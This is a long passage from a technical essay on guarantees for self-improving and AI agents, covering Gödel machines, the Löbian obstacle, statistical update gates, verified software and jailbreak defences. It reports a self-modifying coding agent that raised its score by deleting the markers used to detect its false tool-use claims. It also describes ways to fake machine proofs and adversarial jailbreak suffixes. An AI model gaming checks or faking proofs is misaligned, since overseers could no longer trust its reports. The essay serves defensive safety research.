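Often no available environment model is good enough for a proof. Safe policy improvement can still use recorded experience to give some assurance that a new policy won't be worse than the current one. Delgrange describes the principle as keeping every environment model that is consistent with the data and accepting an update only if it is an improvement under all of them.

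Suppose the robot has used the main aisle 10,000 times and a side aisle 12 times, and the side aisle was 20 seconds faster every time. An ordinary learner might switch to it. But if something blocked the side aisle on one pass in five, there would still be a 7% chance of 12 clear passes in a row, so the robot can't rule out that rate of blockage with 95% confidence. If a blocked trip takes three minutes longer than the main aisle, the side aisle would be 20 seconds slower on average, so the robot has to reject the switch.

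*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method that copies the old policy where data are scarce and optimises freely elsewhere. The robot could improve its driving in the main aisle but would have to use the side aisle exactly as often as before. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) relaxes this rule by allowing small changes where data are scarce, with tighter limits where the uncertainty is greater.

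The guarantee has the form

V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where V is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. In a simple version, the data contain every action at least N times in each of S states, and the new policy is at least as good as the old one in the model estimated from these data. If A is the number of actions and V_max the largest possible value, then

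ζ = V_max/(1 − γ) · √((2/N) · ln(S·A·2^S/δ)).

For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, limiting the possible loss to 10% of V_max requires about 6.3 million examples of each action in each state, or 2.5 billion in total. If a map shows that each action can lead to at most four next states, 2^4 replaces 2^S, and about 380 million examples in total are enough. In both cases, halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of examples needed.

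Laroche and colleagues tested their method on a gridworld and randomly generated MDPs, and a neural-network version on a navigation task. Delgrange concludes that such methods work for small, tabular problems but don't scale to general ones. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends the theory to policies that use a learned environment model. Its theorem requires each update to multiply any action's probability by less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, doubling an action's probability takes about 70 updates. Its algorithm plays Atari games about as well as standard methods do, but Delgrange points out that it doesn't use its environment model to choose actions.

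A policy can also score higher on average while being more dangerous. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 1,000, a policy that makes one extra delivery a day and causes one extra collision every 2,000 days counts as an improvement. The designer still needs a shield or a separate limit on collisions.

### A thousand updates

Suppose a robot considers 1,000 updates in its lifetime, and the test for each has at most a 0.1% chance of passing a harmful update. The union bound limits the chance of at least one error to the sum of the individual chances. Here that sum is 100%, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for all the updates together. If all 1,000 updates were harmful and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 63%.

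To keep the joint failure rate at 5%, each test may fail with probability at most 0.005%. If the score difference between the new and old versions on each task lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality justifies accepting an update at error rate α when its average gain over n fresh tasks exceeds √(2·ln(1/α)/n). The required n is proportional to ln(1/α), which is 3.0 for 5% and 9.9 for 0.005%, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 1,000 takes only about 3.3 times the data. For an observed gain of 2 percentage points, each test needs about 50,000 tasks instead of 15,000.

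Certifying a gain of 1 point instead of 2 takes four times as many tasks, which is a larger increase than going from one update to 1,000 requires. If the number of updates isn't known in advance, the k-th test can have an error rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than 5%, however long the robot runs, and the 1,000th test needs 5.6 times as much data as a single test with a 5% error rate.

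The calculation assumes fresh tasks for every update. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 useless changes on the same 200 tasks, and each change randomly alters the result on a tenth of them. The luckiest change will typically appear to improve the score by about 7 percentage points. An agent that learns from its earlier scores can exploit such luck without anyone intending it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that when agents keep changing the set of candidates, a validation gain is enough only if the range of models they can reach stays bounded relative to the data.

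### The Gödel machine

An agent that rewrites its own program could change the learning method or the test itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as expected reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the code, along with proofs. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved a "target theorem", which states that rewriting now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

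While the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for a better rewrite. If a robot could adopt a rewrite now that saves one second per delivery, or search for another minute and probably find one that saves ten, the target theorem for the first rewrite would be false because continuing to search is better. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

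The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove with the axioms, time and memory it has. To prove that a new route planner is better, the robot would need axioms about how people and pallets move around the warehouse, so it depends on an environment model as much as any other verified system does.

### The Löbian obstacle

A second difficulty would remain even with a perfect environment model. Let T be a proof system, such as standard set theory, and write □φ for "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

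The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If T proves □φ → φ, then adding "φ is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger system that proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that the new axiom doesn't contradict T, so the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. This means "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

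Now suppose an agent that reasons in T wants to install a faster successor that also reasons in T and takes an action only after proving it safe:

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that whenever the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.
2. The agent can't work through all the successor's future proofs in advance. It therefore needs a general principle: for every action, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
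3. Since the agent reasons in T, T itself has to prove this principle.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then already proves that every action is safe, including driving into a shelf at full speed.

If T proves only true statements, it cannot prove the principle, so the agent can't approve the successor by this argument, even if the successor is harmless. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that Gödel machines face the same obstacle when they try to install a successor with the same proof system. A Gödel machine also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than its current code, because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. In that case, the unmodified machine could "prove" anything and might happen to choose the best possible policy.

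The obstacle arises when the only reason to trust a successor is that it will act on correct proofs. Some proofs about a successor avoid this. For example, the job gate keeps the robot's battery from running flat whatever the planner proposes, so an agent can prove that a new planner behind the same gate is safe in this respect without trusting the planner's reasoning.

### Ways round the obstacle

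Adding the missing principle to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step, it reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way, it concludes that the button will be pressed, so it keeps waiting and never presses it.

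In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed using a series of proof systems. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But each successor has a weaker system, so after seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, so the rewrites need not stop. This trust covers only statements that a condition holds at every time step, where a computer can check each step separately. "The robot never touches a person while moving" can have this form if the environment model is computable. Fallenstein and Soares extend the idea to discounted rewards, but still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

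Other proposals restrict the successor or change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing the successor to think but not to act, which could mean limiting the parts of its own code that a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the rules for belief so that Löb's theorem can't be derived.

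Agents that estimate probabilities instead of proving statements may avoid the obstacle too. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) calls it plausible that a system of revisable estimates could trust itself. But one early probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems did.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. If utility depends only on an agent's outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could choose the modified behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying, because no real agent can decide everything in advance. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they must assume that its decisions never conflict, which comes close to assuming the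 self-trust they wanted to explain. Even a complete theorem would show only that the agent keeps its goals, which may be bad.

### Testing instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) drops the requirement of proof. It describes a coding agent that edits its own program, but not the language model it is built on, and then takes a programming test. The system keeps an archive of working versions and can branch off from any of them, so a version that scores poorly may still lead to a better one. Self-modification raised the agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

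These scores show that an agent can improve itself considerably without proofs, but they don't guarantee that the next edit will be harmless. In one experiment, the researchers asked for a version that would no longer falsely claim to have used its tools. One version scored well by deleting the markers that the researchers' program used to detect false claims.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that maintains the archive and selects versions to modify. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems with fewer fixed parts, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects versions differently, using a measure based on a version's whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

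### Statistical and formal gates

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof requirement with a statistical test. The agent may propose any change, but a gate freezes the candidate and sets the test's error rate before drawing fresh tasks. Every test uses up part of a total error budget, even when the candidate fails. With a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every change the gate ever accepts is a real improvement on the chosen measure.

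In one experiment, the agent adjusted a program for numerical integration. A gate that accepted any candidate with a better score on eight sampled tasks let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Wu and colleagues also ran their gate on an image classifier, where it accepted one new version and rejected the next. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to establish its error rate.

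The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot alter the test, the fresh data or the record of the error budget. This restriction would prevent the deletion of the markers, but it also prevents the agent from improving its own gate, so any change to the gate needs a separate argument.

Strict gates may accept almost nothing. With 200 tasks and a 5% error budget split evenly over 30 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of more than 25 percentage points. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several gates over 30 rounds on question-answering and programming tasks, with a pool of 200 tasks for the gates. One of the two versions of the gate from Wu and colleagues accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all runs.

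The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. It also tolerates small losses and corrects for reusing the same tasks. In the experiments, an average of 2.78% of the updates TRUST accepted failed to improve the score on a separate test set, compared with 45.59% for a gate that accepted every apparent gain. The average final improvement was 24.8 percentage points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simpler gate, so accepting fewer bad updates did not reduce overall performance.

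The theorem behind TRUST guarantees much less than these results show. With the settings used, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. Smaller losses don't count as errors, so five updates that each lose 9 points could lower the score by 45 points without violating the guarantee. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much reusing tasks inflates the scores, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining that limit from data.

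A formal gate can give a stronger guarantee about narrower properties. Amin's 2026 proposal has a language model submit each modification with a proof that the modification preserves the system's required properties. A small, fixed program checks the proof before the change takes effect. For the warehouse robot, the proof could establish that a new planner never takes the robot out of the recoverable region, and engineers could still test the planner's usefulness statistically. The robot doesn't have to prove its own reasoning sound, because the engineers have already decided to trust the checker. If the robot proposes a new checker, they have to decide whether to trust that one.

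## Verifying the software the agent runs on

A gate that rejects unsafe updates is useless if a new planner can overwrite the gate's memory, and one programming mistake may be enough to allow that. Suppose the robot's laser scanner sends a message containing a number n followed by n distances, and a program copies the distances into an array with room for 360. If the program doesn't check that n is at most 360, a message with 361 distances overwrites whatever is stored after the array, which might be the braking rate b in the stopping rule. If the extra value changes b from 2 to 20 m/s², the rule lets a robot at top speed accelerate with only 0.32 m of clear floor ahead, although it may need 1.31 m to stop.

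An AI agent depends on several kinds of ordinary software. An operating system shares the processor and memory among programs and keeps each program out of the others' memory. Permission checks limit which requests the agent may make. Encrypted communication lets the agent recognise a genuine instruction from its supervisor, and numerical code does the arithmetic for its neural networks.

Proofs are strongest here because people designed all these parts to follow exact rules. A requirement like "never write past entry 360" has an exact meaning, and published standards define many message formats, whereas nobody can define a person in pixels. The environment model is also more manageable because it describes a processor and an operating system rather than everyone who might walk through a warehouse.

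### seL4 and HACMS

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof about its roughly 8,700 lines of C. They wrote an abstract specification, in which sending a message simply moves it from one program to another. The C code does the same job with pointers and queues. Klein and colleagues defined when a state of the C program represents a state of the specification. They then proved that, from any matching pair of states, whatever the C code does next corresponds to a step the specification allows and leads to another matching pair. By induction, the kernel never does anything the specification rules out.

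The work took about 20 person-years, or one working day for every two lines of C. Earlier testing had exposed 16 bugs in the code, and the proof exposed another 144.

seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that programs can't forge. A program can write to a region of memory only if it holds a capability for that region, and later proofs established that the kernel enforces this. If the planner has no capability for the braking program's memory, the robot has the separation that Sha's Simplex architecture requires. But if the designer gives the planner the wrong capability, the kernel will correctly let it overwrite the braking program. The correctness proof also sets no limit on how long each operation takes, so engineers need a separate timing analysis to show that the braking program runs every 0.1 s.

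The US defence research agency DARPA tried such software on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers put seL4 and other verified components into a quadcopter and an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. In a 2015 exercise, professional attackers started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer system and failed to break into the rest in the six weeks they had. More skilful attackers might have succeeded, but the exercise is a good model for an agent with a learned planner, because the designers assumed that one component was hostile and relied on the others to contain it.

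### Turning tests into theorems

Few software projects can spend 20 person-years on a proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early test in which the AI system Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. The Lean slides from June 2026 report that Ilya Sergey, with Claude's help, later verified a safety check in the programming language Move in 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months.

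In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem went much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes programs, meaning it runs them on huge numbers of partly random inputs and records any crashes.

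Each library already had small test programs that pass the fuzzer's input to it. The researchers turned the expected outcome of these tests into theorems about the compiled test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer expects to hold at some point in the program. If a test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem therefore covers correct output as well as crashes.

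A fuzzer that tries 10,000 inputs a second tests about 315 billion in a year, less than a third of all possible five-byte inputs. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

A proof covers them all with an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. For the scanner program, the prover must show that i is below 360 whenever the program writes entry number i, counting from 0. The proof fails at first because n may be 361, and this failure reveals the bug. Once a programmer adds a check that rejects messages with n above 360, the proof is easy. The loop starts at i = 0 and stops when i reaches n, so i is below n, and therefore below 360, at every write.

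Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow like the one in the scanner program. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the same report. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The project took a few weeks.

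A library that rejected every input without crashing would satisfy many of these theorems. Claude also proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard.

### The modelled computer and the real one

All 239 theorems are about a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Each program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and contains all its library code. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and faulty hardware among the remaining risks. With two threads, for example, one could check that n is at most 360, and the other could then change n before the copying starts. If Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem covers only the repaired version, so a company still running the old one gets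 no guarantee.

Most people also run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux (Anthropic, quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). This setup makes proofs much harder. On the x86 processor that Leip's team modelled, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in musl, the C library in Anthropic's RISC-V programs, has 14 instructions and four jumps.

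Leip's team proved a theorem about every run, from launch to exit, of one x86 program that includes glibc. Any run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but the theorem does not rule out a crash earlier, while glibc is starting up. The theorem assumes that the program runs on a particular processor and that Linux never refuses a request for memory.

Both projects verified compiled instructions instead of source code. A theorem about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translated the code correctly. Engineers can rely on a verified compiler such as CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of software verification. If they verify the instructions directly, they don't have to trust any compiler, and they can use the same processor model for programs written in any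 language.

A program's machine instructions can change whenever somebody edits or recompiles it. Microsoft's team verifies its cryptographic library SymCrypt at the source level. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and the team adapts the proofs as engineers rewrite the code for new hardware. This approach requires a larger trusted base, which includes the translation and the Rust compiler.

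### Signal's protocol

The warehouse robot may enter the cold store only with a supervisor's permission, so it has to know that a message granting permission is genuine. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs of such properties for libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report proofs of four properties, which for the robot would mean:

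- **Handshake secrecy:** nobody else learns the key that the robot and the supervisor first agree on.
- **Authentication:** a message that appears to come from the supervisor really does.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the two devices can agree on new keys that the thief doesn't know.

Signal achieves forward secrecy with a "ratchet". After each message, both devices replace the key k with H(k) and delete k. The function H is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so a thief who obtains H(k) can compute later keys in this chain but not earlier ones. The devices regularly mix in fresh secrets to shut the thief out again.

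In AlphaProof Code, a person guides one AI agent in writing Lean specifications of the program. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, using a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set most phones use. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it shows the program meets the approved specification.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour could get through those in 130 hours, but would need about 16 years of full-time work to read the proofs.

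Chaudhuri and colleagues give two kinds of proof. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as a box that only the right key can open, and rule out flaws in how the protocol uses it. Computational proofs treat messages as strings of bits and put an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. If somebody finds a fast way to solve one of those problems, the theorem remains true but no longer guarantees that the messages are secure.

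EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind verified a small program for one-to-one messaging built around libsignal, not the whole library. DeepMind found no new flaws in the code it verified. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels as outside the verification. If a phone generates predictable keys, an attacker can guess them. A side channel leaks secrets indirectly, for instance when a calculation takes slightly longer for some keys than for others.

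Engineers can cover some of these gaps with tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) treats an AI coding agent as an unreliable author of security software and applies four checks to its work. A prover verifies that the code meets its specification, and the code's output must match the known answers in standard test cases byte for byte. The code must also exchange messages with existing programs such as OpenSSH, and timing tests check for side channels. A program could pass the prover's check and still fail to communicate with any other program if its author misread the protocol when writing the specification.

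### Trusting a proof by an untrusted author

The kernel of a proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so it does not matter whether the author is an expert, a careless student or a hostile AI system. An author who wants to cheat therefore has to avoid proving the intended theorem, and there are three main ways to do that.

One way to fake a proof in Lean is to add an axiom. If the author declares "false" to be an axiom, every theorem follows. Lean also has a placeholder for unfinished proofs, which works like an axiom that supplies whatever is missing. To catch both tricks, engineers have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Anthropic did this for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines and took 11 days to write. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

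A proof may also establish a weaker statement than the one intended. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The change may be hidden in a definition. For example, if a specification defines "moving" as travelling faster than 5 m/s, a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s never counts as moving, so one can prove that it never touches a person while moving even if it can hit someone at 2 m/s.

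A program called a comparator checks that the proved statement matches a trusted one. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used the statement mathematicians had already written for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. New software rarely has such a statement, so somebody has to write and review one first, which raises the difficulties described in the section on specifications.

The author can also exploit a bug in the checker. Ramana Kumar did this with a file on the Collatz conjecture, which two checkers wrongly accepted. No person has read all 17.4 million lines of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but six checkers accepted it. A false proof would have had to trigger a bug in all six.

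Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a bug report is easier to judge than a proof. Anyone can run the input that crashes a program, but a claim about all inputs can fail because of one mistake in a definition, the processor model or the prover. Years of peer review and the reputations of the people behind seL4 and CompCert once gave some protection against empty claims. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine in the old way.

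This worry applies less to the checker and the processor model than to specifications. Thousands of proofs can share one processor model, and engineers can test it by running the same instructions on a real chip. Leip calls these one-time costs. But every new program needs its own specification, so the work of reviewing specifications grows with the number of programs.

### Python and numerical code

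Most machine-learning software uses Python, which has no precise written definition. In practice, the language is defined by what CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 agents to translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviews the result.

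By November 2026 this process had covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reports describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash CPython or corrupt its memory. An agent that can run Python could use such a bug to bypass restrictions enforced inside the same program, so designers should enforce important limits outside that program.

Anthropic's project instead built a new interpreter in Rust for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. That description could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 differences, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

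For numerical code, the specification has to allow for rounding. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs x by weights w and adding up the products. Since the rounded sum depends on the order of addition, the specification can't demand one exact answer, but it can limit the error. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, the sum of n products satisfies

|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁w₁| + … + |xₙwₙ|)

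for any order of addition, provided that nu is below 1 and no number is too large or too small for the computer's number format.

With 32-bit numbers, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so for 4,096 products the error is at most 0.024% of the sum of their sizes. With the common 16-bit format, u is 1/2,048, so nu is 2 and the formula gives no limit. Many graphics processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which makes the limit useful again.

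Engineers can calculate an upper bound on a whole network's error by adding up the errors layer by layer. This works for a small steering network, but in a deep network the bound may become too large to be useful. If each layer can double an error it receives, the bound allows an error to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers, though the actual error is usually far smaller.

Rounding can also break a privacy guarantee. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data were included. The theory assumes noise of unlimited precision, but computers round numbers, so some noisy results can occur only for certain true answers. An attack by Ilya Mironov exploited this. SampCert, a verified program described in the Lean slides, avoids the problem by drawing its noise from whole numbers, and more than 12,000 lines of Lean prove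 that it draws them with the right probabilities. Amazon uses SampCert in a service for analysing shared data. It generates one type of noise more than twice as fast as a widely used unverified library.

### The network as data

These proofs don't depend on what the neural network has learned, because the surrounding software treats its weights as data. If the camera network fails to recognise a worker in a dark jacket, verified numerical code computes the same "no person" answer that the exact network would give. Verified encryption delivers the purchasing agent's message intact whether it contains an order for paper or the company's confidential price list.

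The proofs rule out some ways of bypassing a shield. With a verified kernel and suitable capabilities, the planner can't overwrite the stopping rule. With a verified message reader, a malicious supplier can't use a malformed invoice to take over the purchasing agent's computer. The supplier can still send a well-formed invoice with a false account number, and whether the agent pays it depends on the permission rules and the model.

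## What can be proved about large language models

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A gate can stop the purchasing agent's model from paying a stranger, but the model also writes emails to suppliers, and no small program can check whether a negotiating email is honest. Guaranteeing that the emails are honest would require a proof about the model itself.

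Three obstacles make it hard to prove properties such as honesty for a large language model. The model and the number of possible prompts are both enormous, nobody has a formal definition of honesty, and the trained network may have no short explanation on which to base a proof. These problems are largely independent, so a perfect definition of honesty, for example, would not solve the problem of size.

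### Size

The largest network in the VNN-COMP problems described earlier has 138 million parameters, and verifiers can handle it only because the questions about it are narrow. Some language models have about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many. Almost all language models are transformers, and even the competition's vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters, are hard to verify.

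A large language model also has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^33 years. A proof can cover inputs without trying each one, as the proof about the robot's brakes does for infinitely many speeds. But that proof relies on a simple formula that links speed to stopping distance, and nobody has such a formula for text.

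Verifiers therefore cover small regions of inputs. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual task as proving that the network's answer stays the same if the vectors of a given sentence move by at most some distance ε. The proof also covers replacing a word with a synonym if the synonym's vector lies within that distance of the original word's.

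The hard part to verify is attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different words. It takes a weighted average of values computed from the words, and a word with score s gets a weight proportional to e^s. Suppose two words have the values 4 and 10, and each score can lie between −1 and 1, so each weight is between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic treats the weights separately and gives an upper bound of 0.88 × 4 + 0.88 × 10 = 12.3, although no average of 4 and 10 can exceed 10. The true maximum is about 9.3.

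*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises this step exactly. Raising a word's score pulls the average towards that word's value, so the average is highest when every word whose value is above the average has its highest possible score and every other word has its lowest. For 100 words, a verifier can sort the values and try about 100 places to divide the list, instead of trying 2^100 combinations of scores. But the scores come from multiplying uncertain vectors, and any looseness left in the bounds after one layer carries into the next. In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues verified networks of up to 12 layers, but these were small networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is another paper on certifying attention.

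### No definition of honest or harmless

Proving that small changes to the vectors don't affect a model's output does little to show that the model handles meaning correctly. "Approve" and "reject" appear in similar sentences, so training may place their vectors close together, yet a purchasing agent has to treat them differently. "Cancel the order" and "we no longer need those chairs" can mean the same thing, but they have different numbers of words, so no small change to the vectors turns one into the other. Emanuele La Malfa and Marta Kwiatkowska made a similar criticism in 2022 and argued for definitions of robustness based on language instead of distance.

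Defining honesty directly is harder. If an honest email is one that contains only true statements, an innocent mistake counts as a lie. Defining it instead as one that contains only what the model believes requires a definition of belief in terms of a trillion numbers. Harm depends on the reader, because the same dosage table can help a nurse and endanger someone else. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to.

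Researchers usually replace the missing definition with an oracle, a program that classifies replies as acceptable or unacceptable. The oracle may search for forbidden phrases or be another neural network trained to recognise insults. Researchers can then prove a theorem about the replies the oracle accepts, but the theorem does not rule out a polite threat that the oracle fails to detect.

Some requirements have exact definitions, such as "never include the company's bank password". A designer can usually enforce these with a filter that checks each reply before it is sent, without proving anything about the model. This doesn't work when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to verify the model itself.

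### Erasing parts of a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by apparently meaningless tokens found by a search program. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a separate safety filter to label prompts as harmful or harmless. To protect against added endings of up to 20 tokens, the defence creates 20 shorter versions of the prompt by erasing the last token, the last two, and so on. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels the original or any shorter version as harmful.

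Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request P and an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end. One of the shorter versions that the defence checks is then exactly P, so the defence rejects the prompt. This proof works for a neural network filter of any size, because it depends only on the filter's output for P.

If the filter doesn't recognise P, the theorem guarantees nothing, and an attacker who rewords the request may get past the filter. The extra checks also cause false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt with an independent probability of 1%, the defence would reject 19% of harmless prompts. If an attacker could scatter 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt of 120, there would be more than 10^22 ways to choose which 20 to erase.

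Randomised smoothing, a method first used for images, classifies altered copies of the input and takes the majority result. The 2023 paper adapted it to added endings and found that its guarantee is weaker than that of erase-and-check. Most of the shortened prompts must be classified as harmful, so the guarantee fails once the attacker's ending is at least half as long as the longest ending the defence erases. For example, if the defence erases up to 20 tokens, the guarantee fails for endings of ten tokens or more.

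A designer can also randomise the prompt before the main model answers it. Suppose the program makes 11 copies of the prompt, erases each token with a probability of 10%, and uses the majority answer from the model. A 20-token attack stays intact in about 12% of copies. If it works only when intact, it succeeds in a majority of copies about once in 1,200 attempts. But that condition is an assumption about the model, and an attack may still work with some tokens missing. Without the assumption, the designer can rely only on copies in which all 20 attack tokens are erased. For this to happen in more than half of the copies, the program would have to erase about 97% of tokens, which would also destroy most legitimate requests.

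*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs the disrupted prompt. It reports a theoretical guarantee and good results against attackers who adapt to the defence. As with the other methods, the guarantee concerns attacks on a prompt and doesn't establish that the model's ordinary answers are true or harmless.

### Bounds on what a model writes

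The verifier BEAVER bounds the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a rule. Suppose a supplier asks the purchasing agent for its maximum price, which is $500, and the rule is that the reply must not contain that number. The model starts its reply with "Sorry" with probability 70%, with "500" with probability 20%, and with something else with probability 10%. Any reply that starts with "500" breaks the rule, so the probability of an acceptable reply is at most 80%.

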